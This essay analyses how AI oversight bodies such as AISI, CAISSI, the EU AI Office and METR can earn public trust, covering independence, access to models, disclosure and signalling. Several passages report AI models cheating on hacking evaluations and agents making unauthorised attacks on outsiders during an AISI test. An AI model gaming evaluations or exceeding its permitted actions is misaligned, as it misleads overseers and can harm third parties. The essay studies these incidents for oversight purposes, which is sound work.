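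Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, conclude that independence on paper is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In the data on competition authorities, Germany's ended the period with five stars despite having some of the weakest legal protection, while Mexico's got three stars with the strongest. Jordana and Rosas (2014), in *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, studied banking regulators in 81 countries and found that the benefits of independence depended largely on a country's politics.

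The main drawback of independence is weaker democratic control. Carrigan and Poole (2015) warn that independence can make a regulator less accountable, less open, and possibly easier for industry to capture. Someone has to decide how much delay or expense to accept for more safety, and voters can remove a minister more easily than a protected official. Elected politicians can limit this loss of control by setting the body's goals and budget in public, several years ahead, while the body alone decides what to test and report.

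In the United States, protection from dismissal has become much harder to guarantee. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that in June the court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and ruled that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. That commission was among the most independent and highest-rated authorities in the competition study. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that, in a separate ruling, the court found that the government should have let a Federal Reserve director argue her case before firing her. The court kept that decision narrow, so a new AI regulator probably couldn't rely on it.

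The American Enterprise Institute suggests that rules fixed for a set period can partly replace officials' protection from dismissal. For example, a law could require an oversight body to test every model above a certain size and publish the results within 90 days. The president could still replace the body's director, but the new director would have less discretion over which models to test and when to publish the results.

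### The power to obtain models

Even a perfect test is useless on a model that the tester never receives. If a developer has ten models and an oversight body with perfect tests examines nine of them and finds nothing wrong, that result gives the public no assurance about the tenth.

If an oversight body tests nine of a developer's ten models and finds none dangerous, the value of that result depends on who chose the model left out. Suppose one of the ten is dangerous. If the body left one out at random, it had only a 10% chance of missing the dangerous one, so a clean record would be surprising. If the developer knew which model was dangerous and held it back, a clean record was certain, so the nine good results are no evidence about whether the developer has a dangerous model.

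To put numbers on this, suppose that before the tests it was equally likely that one model was dangerous and that none was. If the missing model was picked at random, the clean record reduces the chance that one is dangerous to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 9\%.$$

If the developer picked it, the chance is still 50%.

The same method shows how access compares with skill. Let *w* be the chance that the dangerous model is the one held back, and *h* the chance that the tests catch it if they get to examine it. If there is a dangerous model, the chance of a clean record is

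$$1 - (1 - w)h.$$

| How the body gets its models | Danger caught if tested | Clean record if one model is dangerous | Chance of danger after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, with one left out at random | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| All ten models | 60% | 40% | 29% |
| Nine, chosen by a developer with an even chance of spotting the danger | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Nine, chosen by a developer that knows the danger | 100% | 100% | 50% |

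Mediocre tests by a body with the right to test every model are more informative here than perfect tests of only the models a developer chooses to submit. A body that lacks the resources to test everything should at least choose its own sample, as the technicians in Gujarat did.

The example assumes that developers would hold back one model even if all ten were safe, perhaps to protect a trade secret. If developers with nothing to hide handed over everything, a refusal would reveal that a model was dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A body with no legal powers can do something similar by publishing every refusal.

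Voluntary access also discourages candour. A tester that embarrasses a developer may not get the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this could lead testers to soften their conclusions. They favour standard terms that settle access and reporting in advance. A legal right of access to models would protect testers better, but developers' engineers might then answer only the questions the law requires, when they would otherwise have helped explain odd results.

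Handing over a model also creates a risk of theft. Testers can reduce this risk by working in a secure environment, which can be on the company's premises as long as the company can't watch or influence the tests.

The body or another institution must then be able to act on its findings. The competition study measured powers to open investigations, impose fines and make rules, but it can't show that the body doing the analysis must hold all of them. An AI testing institute can leave penalties to a regulator if one exists and takes the institute's findings seriously.

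### Publishing findings and reasons

Requiring an oversight body to publish its findings makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result and lets other experts look for mistakes. Its reasons matter as much as its conclusions, because if it reports only that a model is "acceptable", readers can't tell whether the model passed easily or someone lowered the standard.

Direct evidence on such a duty in AI is hard to find, but financial auditing offers some clues. Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits may be better when auditors disclose their terms, and that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. Giving reasons can also become a formality. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 US federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks that agencies often mention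 comments to protect themselves in court.

Complete openness would be dangerous. A report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and developers who knew the exact test questions could train their models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and giving the public a summary or an edited version.

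The public can't tell what was removed from an edited document. One answer is to let a second body read both versions. Brundage and colleagues mention a case in which METR saw the uncensored version of a company's safety document and could say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. Readers then have to trust METR, but only on that question.

### Outside checks

An independent body can be lazy or biased without anyone noticing, so someone else needs to watch it. Yet in the competition study, authorities with more duties to report to politicians tended to have worse ratings. An otherwise average authority's chance of a four-star rating fell from 20% to about 12% when its formal accountability rose to the top fifth.

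The link was not significant in every version of the analysis, and it may depend on the kind of accountability. Most of the duties were routine, such as sending parliament an annual plan or budget. These take time and may reveal little about the quality of the agency's work. An agency that has to please politicians after each decision may also start to anticipate what they want.

Checks by other experts look more promising. Authorities in EU countries exchange information and good practice, and they tended to have better ratings, although this result was only sometimes significant. In Gujarat, repeat readings by technicians were part of a package that worked. An AI institute could likewise let a foreign institute repeat a random sample of its tests. This would take up scarce experts' time, but it would show much more than another annual report.

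Courts can stop an oversight body from exceeding its powers or ignoring the law, as one did with the new US vaccine panel, but judges can't usually tell whether a model evaluation is good science. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that people trust institutions more when power is subject to such checks than when it depends on the goodwill of individuals. Their argument is theoretical and concerns trust more than the quality of the institution's work.

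### Learning from accidents

When a regulator investigates an accident, its own rules may be among the causes, which gives it a reason to blame something else. In transport, the United States dealt with this problem by having a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigate accidents. The board was originally part of the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it independent in 1974 because the department's own rules and operations could be at fault.

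The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has no power to regulate or fine anyone. Even so, NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* reports that 82% of its closed safety recommendations led to the action it had asked for. That figure is the board's own and leaves out recommendations that are still open, but it does suggest that a body without legal force can have influence if people respect its work.

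Such independence is expensive. The NTSB has about 400 employees and a $145 million budget, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* (2026). AI has far fewer trained investigators than aviation, so a permanent board of that size would compete with testing institutes for staff. A small team that could call in outside experts after a serious accident might be enough at first. It could examine testing institutes as well as companies, so an institute like AISI would not be the only judge of its own accident.

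Investigators also need to hear about accidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering incident reporting for advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### A public voice in setting priorities

A skilled and independent body can still work on the wrong problems. Technical skill can't settle how many false alarms are worth accepting, and experts don't agree on what AI regulation is for. Wei and colleagues found 14 different goals across 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

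The usual way to consult the public is to invite written comments, which favours people with time and expertise. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments on AI and excluded 10,452 as too short to contain much evidence. Individuals had written about 80% of the short ones. Excluding them was sensible for a study of evidence, but a regulator that read comments the same way would hardly hear from ordinary people. The researchers also left out mass campaigns, because earlier work had found they have little measurable influence on final rules.

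When an oversight body sets priorities, it needs comments such as "I care more about fraud than about delays," even though they contain no evidence. It would do better to ask the public about values separately, through surveys or a randomly chosen panel of citizens, and leave the measurements to its staff. But consultation takes time, and whoever writes the questions can influence the answers. The body also shouldn't consult the public on individual results, since a popular model may still be dangerous.

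### Proposals for AI auditors

Many recent proposals would have private auditors do some of this work. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that policymakers, industry leaders and advocates support the idea. In September 2026 the governor of California signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, one of the companies that would face such audits, supports requiring them.

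Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. Their auditors would examine a whole company, including its models, its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The first of the plan's four levels of assurance corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels.

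The plan also calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. This body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the plan's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from more auditing, but these safeguards would restrict those organisations too.

The biggest unresolved question is who should pay AI auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), the Transparency Coalition expects them to act like financial accounting firms, which is only partly reassuring because companies generally choose and pay those firms. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and mention insurers, industry levies and regulator-run funds as possible sources of money, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend an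 alternative.

The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to try a levy first. A regulator could collect it, assign auditors at random and pay for a second team to repeat some of their work. There are so few qualified auditors that the assignments would sometimes not really be random, and a company might get a team that didn't know its systems. But the scheme would be easier to set up now than after auditors had come to depend on their clients.

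### Which features can replace one another?

For a testing body to warn the public about a dangerous model, it has to obtain the model, detect the danger and report it honestly. If *a*, *d* and *r* are the chances that each step succeeds once the previous one has, the chance of a warning is

$$a \times d \times r.$$

Suppose a body has a 50% chance of obtaining the model and a 90% chance of success at each of the other two steps. The public would then get a warning about 41% of the time. Perfect tests would raise this only to 45%, while raising the chance of access to 90% would bring it to 73%. If any of the three chances is zero, improving the other two has no effect.

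Features that help with the same step can therefore often stand in for each other, but features that help with different steps can't.

| Feature | What could partly replace it |
|---|---|
| Large expert staff | Tests shared with other countries |
| Long cooling-off periods | Narrow roles for recent company employees |
| Protection from ministers | Fixed rules on what to test and publish |
| Legal right to models | Standard contracts, with every refusal made public |
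| Power to punish | A separate regulator that acts on findings |
| Full publication | A second body that reads the complete report |
| Permanent accident investigator | An outside inquiry after each serious accident |
| Public consultation | Elected politicians who set goals openly |

To deserve trust, an oversight body seems to need four things in some form: enough skill to find the danger, access that the developer doesn't control, freedom to report bad news, and a check by someone outside the body. The outside check does not enter the formula directly, but without it nobody would know if *a*, *d* or *r* had fallen.

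## How can a trustworthy body show that it is one?

A trustworthy body can show that it is one by doing things that an untrustworthy body would find difficult or damaging to copy. Calling itself independent and rigorous is little evidence, since an untrustworthy body would use the same words. Outsiders can't see whether the staff are skilled or whether the director gives in to developers, so they have to infer this from what the body does.

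### The problem of impostors

*Trust in Signs*, by the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, analyses how someone deciding whether to trust a stranger infers hidden qualities, such as honesty, from observable features, such as a uniform or a confident manner. The inference is difficult because dishonest people also gain from being trusted, so they imitate whatever earns trust. A burglar may dress as a gas engineer, so the person at the door has to judge whether the uniform is good evidence that he is one before she can decide whether to trust him. *Trust as Type Detection* (Bacharach and Gambetta, 2001) treats trust as an attempt to work out which type of person one is dealing with.

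A signal works best if sending it pays for a trustworthy body and doesn't pay for an impostor. Let *B* be what a body gains when the public trusts it, and let $c_T$ and $c_U$ be the cost of the signal to a trustworthy and an untrustworthy body. The signal separates the two completely when

$$c_T < B < c_U.$$

Suppose that public trust is worth 5 points to any testing institute, and that an institute can offer to let outside scientists repeat a random sample of its tests. A good institute would lose 2 points in staff time by doing this. A bad one would lose 10, because the scientists would expose its work, so only the good institute has a reason to make the offer. A press release costs almost nothing, so both institutes will issue one. An impressive headquarters costs a lot, but it costs the bad institute no more than the good one, so it isn't a useful signal either.

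The share of impostors also depends on how hard people look for them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game and finds that even moderately accurate checks can keep imitation rare when the stakes are high. In the model, that share depends on how much potential victims care about catching impostors, not on how much impostors stand to gain.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a check costs *k*, catches an impostor with probability *a*, and saves the victim a loss of *L* when it does. If a share *s* of bodies are impostors, checking is worthwhile when $s\,a\,L > k$. If impostors become more common than that, people check more and imitation stops paying. If they become rarer, people stop checking and imitation returns. The share of impostors therefore settles at about

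$$s = \frac{k}{a\,L}.$$

With a cost of 1, a loss of 100 and checks that work only half the time, about 2% of bodies would be impostors.

A citizen who investigated a testing institute would bear the whole burden and receive a tiny share of the benefit. For any one person *L* is small, so hardly anyone checks. Journalists, academics and rival institutes have more to gain from finding bad work, so a body's signals are mostly useful when such people are paying attention.

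### How much should an act change someone's mind?

Few acts separate good bodies from bad ones completely. Bayes's theorem gives the right response to the rest. Let *p* be the probability that a body is trustworthy before anyone sees what it does, *t* the share of trustworthy bodies that would perform some act, and *u* the share of untrustworthy bodies that would. After the act, the probability becomes

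$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,u}.$$

The table uses invented figures and starts from even odds. The last column applies the same rule to a body that fails to perform the act.

| Act | Trustworthy bodies that do it | Untrustworthy bodies that do it | Chance of trustworthiness if it happens | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting a demanding outside review | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Issuing a glossy annual report | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
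| Publishing every result by a fixed deadline | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |

A glossy report is only weak evidence that an oversight body is trustworthy, because nearly all bodies issue one, good or bad. Readers who ask only whether a good body would issue a report will find it reassuring, so they also need to ask how likely a bad body is to issue one.

The bottom row shows that missing a deadline is strong evidence against a body's trustworthiness, while meeting one is only weak evidence for it. Committing to a timetable therefore helps the public notice when a body fails to publish. Without that commitment, people can't tell whether a body that stops publishing, as CAISSI did, has something to hide or never planned to publish more.

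How much people should trust the institute also depends on how much they trusted it before. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is trustworthy should move to 40% after it invites the review, so she may respond sensibly and still distrust it. A second act of equal strength would take her to 80% if the two acts were independent evidence, but it would move her less if the same communications office arranged both.

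Signals can also become less reliable. If untrustworthy bodies learned that the public rewards outside reviews, and half of them started to commission friendly ones, the 86% in the table would fall to about 55%.

### Which acts are hard to fake?

**Unwelcome findings.** *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill to get their models, so publishing a result that embarrasses a developer can put that access at risk. AISI has published such results anyway. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Three days earlier, Kelly had relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models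 from AISI until American officials had tested them.

An institute that was too close to developers would probably have kept quiet about alarming results. But such results also help a testing institute, because its budget depends on ministers taking the dangers of AI seriously. Results that the institute or the government would dislike are better evidence of honesty. For example, AISI might report that a danger it had warned about was smaller than it had thought, or that a system the government had just bought was unsafe.

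**Rulings against powerful developers.** Japan's new nuclear authority refused to let a reactor restart in 2024. The refusal is informative because the authority's predecessor would probably not have refused. Punishment in general is a poorer guide. People tend to approve of it, so a weak regulator can win applause by fining an unpopular company. A ruling is more informative if the developer has powerful friends, and if a court later finds that the evidence supports the ruling.

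Inviting a hostile review could be the best way for a body to show that it is trustworthy, but a lot depends on the reviewer. A hostile reviewer would gain from finding mistakes, such as an academic with a rival method or a developer that thinks the institute treated it unfairly. A colleague from the same small field may give an honest review, but the body takes less of a risk by choosing one.

The reviewer's freedom to publish matters too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. They state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. This is useful, but it leaves the same doubt as OpenAI's approval of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could help by publishing a running count of how many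 reviews it starts and how many are published.

Admitting a mistake is evidence that a body is trustworthy if the mistake was serious and outsiders would not have discovered it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models, and that in May others had probed its systems. Hardly anyone would have found out otherwise, which counts in METR's favour. But METR believed that nobody had reached any sensitive information, so the admission can't have harmed it much.

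**Public board meetings** are the easiest sign of trustworthiness to imitate, because a board can settle everything important in private beforehand. They are more useful if the board publishes its papers in advance and members sometimes disagree in public. People may value the meetings even if they never watch one. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) tested the idea that citizens respond better to the mere possibility of seeing government information than to the information itself. That preference would be sensible if someone else checked the information, but it would also benefit a body that nobody checked.

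### Explaining decisions

Bayes's theorem says how people should respond to openness. Experiments show how they do respond, and the effects are mostly small.

In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues had 1,546 Dutch adults each read about one of three real regulators, which supervise schools, health care and financial markets. A control group saw only a general description of the regulator. Everyone else also read an invented story in which the regulator caught an institution breaking the rules, gave it a second chance, and imposed a sanction a year later. Some saw only the decision to impose the sanction, while others also read how the regulator had reached it, why, or both.

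Overall, people who read about the decisions trusted the regulator more than the control group did. The text people read accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. The increase was clear for the schools and health regulators but not statistically significant for the financial one. Giving reasons raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation only for the schools regulator.

An AI testing institute probably has more in common with the financial regulator than with the schools or health inspectorates. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what the financial regulator did, compared with 59% for the schools inspectorate and 54% for the health inspectorate. Grimmelikhuijsen and his colleagues suggest that the regulator's work may be too abstract and technical for information about a decision to make it feel less distant to people.

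Openness may not have caused the increase in trust. The control group received no explanation, but it also never learned that the regulator had punished anyone. Participants generally approved more of the sanction than of the second chance, so some of them may have trusted the regulator more because it was tough. The experiment also had no version in which the regulator made a bad decision for bad reasons. It therefore shows that a plausible explanation can raise trust, but not that people can use one to tell a good regulator from a bad one.

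Other experiments have found that openness can backfire, particularly on controversial subjects. The Dutch researchers describe one by De Fine Licht and colleagues, in which people read about a school's new rules of conduct. Participants were more willing to accept the rules when they learned the reasons for them, but not when they learned about the discussions behind them. An AI oversight body that wants people to understand a decision should probably give its reasons first and make the minutes available to those who want to check them.

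### Stating uncertainty

Officials often worry that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust afterwards, with higher scores meaning more trust.

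| How the text presented the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly affect trust in the number or in the writers. The verbal warning clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers, though the drop in trust in the writers was not repeated in the second experiment. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted a number, but not how they reacted to uncertainty about it.

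A later study of 10,519 participants, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), used COVID-19 statistics. It found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. Averages like these can conceal opposite reactions. In earlier studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

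Officials therefore have little to fear from giving a range. But when van der Bles and colleagues made the range half as wide for some people and twice as wide for others in their second experiment, this had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Participants noticed the range but paid little attention to its size, possibly because they had nothing to compare it with. A careless institute could exploit this by printing a narrow range that its tests didn't justify. An institute could help readers by giving them a comparison, for example by saying that this year's range is twice as wide as last year's because the institute had the model for only three days.

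Some uncertainty can't be sensibly expressed as a range. In November 2026 AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, in which AISI calls it "highly uncertain" how far this will go. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AISI also admitted that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The experiments concerned facts about the past and present, so they are a poor guide to how people would react to this letter. A verbal warning was the honest choice because an exact forecast would have been misleading.

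### When candour lowers acceptance

Candour can make people trust an authority more but also make them less willing to accept what it recommends. In large experiments in the United States and Denmark, reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen and colleagues (2021) described a vaccine to people either vaguely or in detail, and varied whether the details were good or bad. People who read openly about drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more than people who had read vague reassurance.

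The German interview study *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust* describes a similar tension. It concludes that the public needs open information about scientific results to trust the process, but is also sensitive to worrying messages about side effects.

For a health authority in a pandemic, this is a dilemma, since a fall in vaccination can lead to deaths. It should be less of one for an AI testing institute, which has no duty to get people to use a model. If a frank report makes hospitals hesitate to buy a chatbot, that may be the right outcome. The institute's ministers may disagree if they are also trying to attract AI companies to the country.

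Candour about a product's faults can reduce public acceptance of it, which makes candour a better signal of trustworthiness. An authority that cares only about acceptance has a reason to leave the faults out. If candour always increased acceptance as well as trust, such authorities would be candid too, and people could learn less from it.

### Information that people can assess

O'Neill's complaint about evidence that non-experts can't use implies that any institution that publishes information must make sure its audience can find that information, understand it and judge whether it is true.

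A survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines suggests how much clear communication can matter. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35% of them said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, while about 61% felt that important information was missing. The figures may exaggerate the effect, because people aren't always right about why they hold an opinion and these people already had doubts.

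O'Neill's demand fits with signalling theory. An untrustworthy institute can easily publish 900 pages that few people will read in full. It takes a greater risk if it makes a short, clear claim that somebody could prove wrong. If an institute writes that a model "offers limited uplift to novices", few people could say what evidence would count against this. If it instead writes that 5 of 20 novices completed a laboratory task with the model and 4 of 20 with a search engine, a journalist can see that the difference is small and ask whether 20 people were enough. A scientist can repeat the test, but would need a technical report to do so.

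The public needs to know who has checked the details, even though it doesn't need all of them. A useful summary would therefore identify the outsiders who had seen the full results, what they were free to publish, and where they disagreed.

### AISI's accident

The accident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the summer of 2026 is the best test so far of how an AI oversight body behaves when it has something embarrassing to report. AISI's security staff discovered on 28 July that agents had acted against outsiders, and its *Incident Report* (2026) was public by 5 August. The report says that this happened in 10 of 122 runs of the test, and that AISI had found no resulting real-world harm. On 1 October, with its promised changes in place, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing.

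The accident is evidence against AISI's competence. The activity had begun on 25 July, so it continued for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI admits that it caught the problem through general monitoring after the fact, had set up some of the tasks incorrectly, and had kept relying on a risk judgement it had made for weaker models. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

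AISI's response was better. Its staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and then went through all 122 runs. Suppose that 10% of competent institutes and 30% of incompetent ones would have an accident like this. Starting from even odds, the accident lowers the chance that AISI is competent to 25%. If a competent institute is also twice as likely as an incompetent one to react so quickly, the response raises that chance to 40%. These numbers are invented, and the first pair may overstate how much the accident counts against AISI, which says the settings it used were common practice among evaluators. If most good institutes were taking the same risk, the accident was partly bad luck.

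Honesty is a separate question, and the disclosure counts in AISI's favour. How much it counts depends on whether AISI could have kept the accident secret. That would have been difficult, because people outside AISI had already noticed suspicious activity and one of them had helped to stop it. Suppose an honest institute would disclose such an accident 90% of the time, and a dishonest one would do so 50% of the time, for fear that someone else would reveal it. If AISI was equally likely to be honest or dishonest before the disclosure, the disclosure raises the probability that it is honest only to 64%. If nobody outside had known, and a dishonest institute would have disclosed the accident just 10% of the time, the disclosure would raise that probability to 90%.

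AISI's account of its own decisions is stronger evidence that it is trustworthy than the announcement itself. It disclosed that it was relying on an outdated judgement about risk, which outsiders had no way of knowing, when it could have put all the blame on the models. But it also flattered itself, calling itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and saying that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour, although the test was not looking for it.

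AISI seems unlikely to have staged the accident for publicity, because it made the institute's own supervision look poor. Country News, for instance, said the report showed how "lax" the safeguards around testing agents were. Still, a frightening accident could be good publicity for an institute that warns about AI, and Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether incidents of this kind were a stunt to show off developers' new tools. There is no sign that AISI lost access to models because of its candour. A US official explained the White House's request in September as the usual policy for new American models, and Kelly's account doesn't connect it with the accident.

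The National Cyber Security Centre supported AISI's changes after the accident, but it is part of the same government. On 23 October AISI (2026) published a further study of the accident, on why the models behaved as they did, and Anthropic analysed the same question itself. Neither analysis replaces an outside examination of how AISI's managers came to accept the risk.

In August AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still discussing its scope. METR does similar work, so it knows what to look for but may sympathise with a fellow evaluator. METR's own initial search had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its tests. The review would reveal most about AISI if it covered the managers' decisions and METR could publish it without AISI's approval. AISI also said it was searching its past tests for similar behaviour it might have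 missed. If it finds and publishes an old case that nobody else knows about, that will be better evidence of honesty than the August disclosure was.

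## How do today's AI oversight bodies measure up?

None of today's AI oversight bodies combines enough skill, secure access to models, freedom to report bad news and a strong outside check. The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers but few people to use them. AISI has the skill but no legal right to access models, METR sees only what companies choose to show it, and CAISI has stopped publishing its findings.

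The table compares the four bodies in early December 2026, with METR as the example of a private evaluator.

| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | EU AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Inside the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Inside a ministry | Inside the European Commission | No company funding, but companies control access |
| Competence | $10 million a year, staff departures, acting head | About $80 million a year, over 100 technical staff, one serious testing accident | 36 people in its evaluation unit | Specialist testers, often with little time |
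| Powers | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models, and fine | None |
| Openness | Has stopped publishing its reports | Publishes selected findings, including unwelcome ones | Little public detail on its first inquiries | Publishes reports, some after company review |
| Outside checks | Congress | Parliament, and a planned METR review | European Parliament, courts, expert panel, advisory forum | No public overseer |

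The rows don't add up to a score, since a body that can't obtain a model gains little from its other strengths.

### CAISSI

CAISSI tests models from the country that builds most of the leading ones, but its budget is very small. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation that ABC News carried on 8 November. If a tester costs $250,000 a year, which is only a guess, the budget would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing. Forty people may be too few to specialise in biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control.

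The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Other staff have left too. This turnover makes it harder for the remaining testers to plan ahead or resist pressure, though it doesn't prove that they do poor work.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, so outsiders can't check the quality of its work. Congress began asking why in August. Outsiders can't tell whether the reason is innocent, such as a staff shortage or findings too sensitive to release, or whether someone wanted to spare a developer or the administration embarrassment.

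The most disputed change is in CAISSI's relationship with the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently become involved with CAISSI, and that CAISSI's leaders had been asked to report to it informally. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

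CAISI was never independent of the President, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to him. But an informal arrangement may leave fewer records than a formal one. If a senior official changes a conclusion in writing, Congress or a journalist may eventually obtain the document, whereas a change made by phone is much harder to trace.

Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a tiny division inside a large department is easy to ignore. Developers may also cooperate more readily with a tester that has the President's attention. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But prominence helps the public only if the findings are published, and funding that depends on the President's favour can be withdrawn after an unwelcome result.

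The rest of the American testing system is also opaque. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also found that many details of the new process were confidential. Without them, outsiders don't know what a company has agreed to or what would count as failing. In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them.

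There are some signs of a firmer approach. On 9 October, the President's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A few days later, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote a letter urging the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Mandatory tests would help with access but would do little for public trust if the results stayed secret.

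Nobody should now count on CAISSI to warn the public about a dangerous model. Officials who can read its reports may have good reason to rely on its measurements, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. Publishing the reports it has held back since the summer, with sensitive details removed, would give outsiders something to judge.

### AISI

AISI's main weakness is that its access to models is not guaranteed. Developers provide it voluntarily, and events this autumn showed that the US government can interrupt it too.

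On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The administration said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That concern is reasonable when a model is good at finding security flaws. But such a request means that AISI can lose access even if it has done nothing wrong and the developer doesn't want to withhold anything.

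Anthropic had already held back one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to a set of American organisations. METR, a small charity, had the model for 10 business days and was able to test it, but the world's best-funded state institute was not.

The administration soon reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October, summarized by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

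AISI regained access 17 days after the first press report, but it may have gone without new models for longer, since Kelly notes that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Even 17 days is longer than AISI's automated tests take, so a block of that length could cover the whole period in which a developer would have accepted comments before release.

The reversal restored AISI's permission, but AISI still has no legal right to access any model. A British law could create that right, but a company might then face a legal demand from the British government and a contrary request from the US government. American officials have a lot of influence in such a conflict. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

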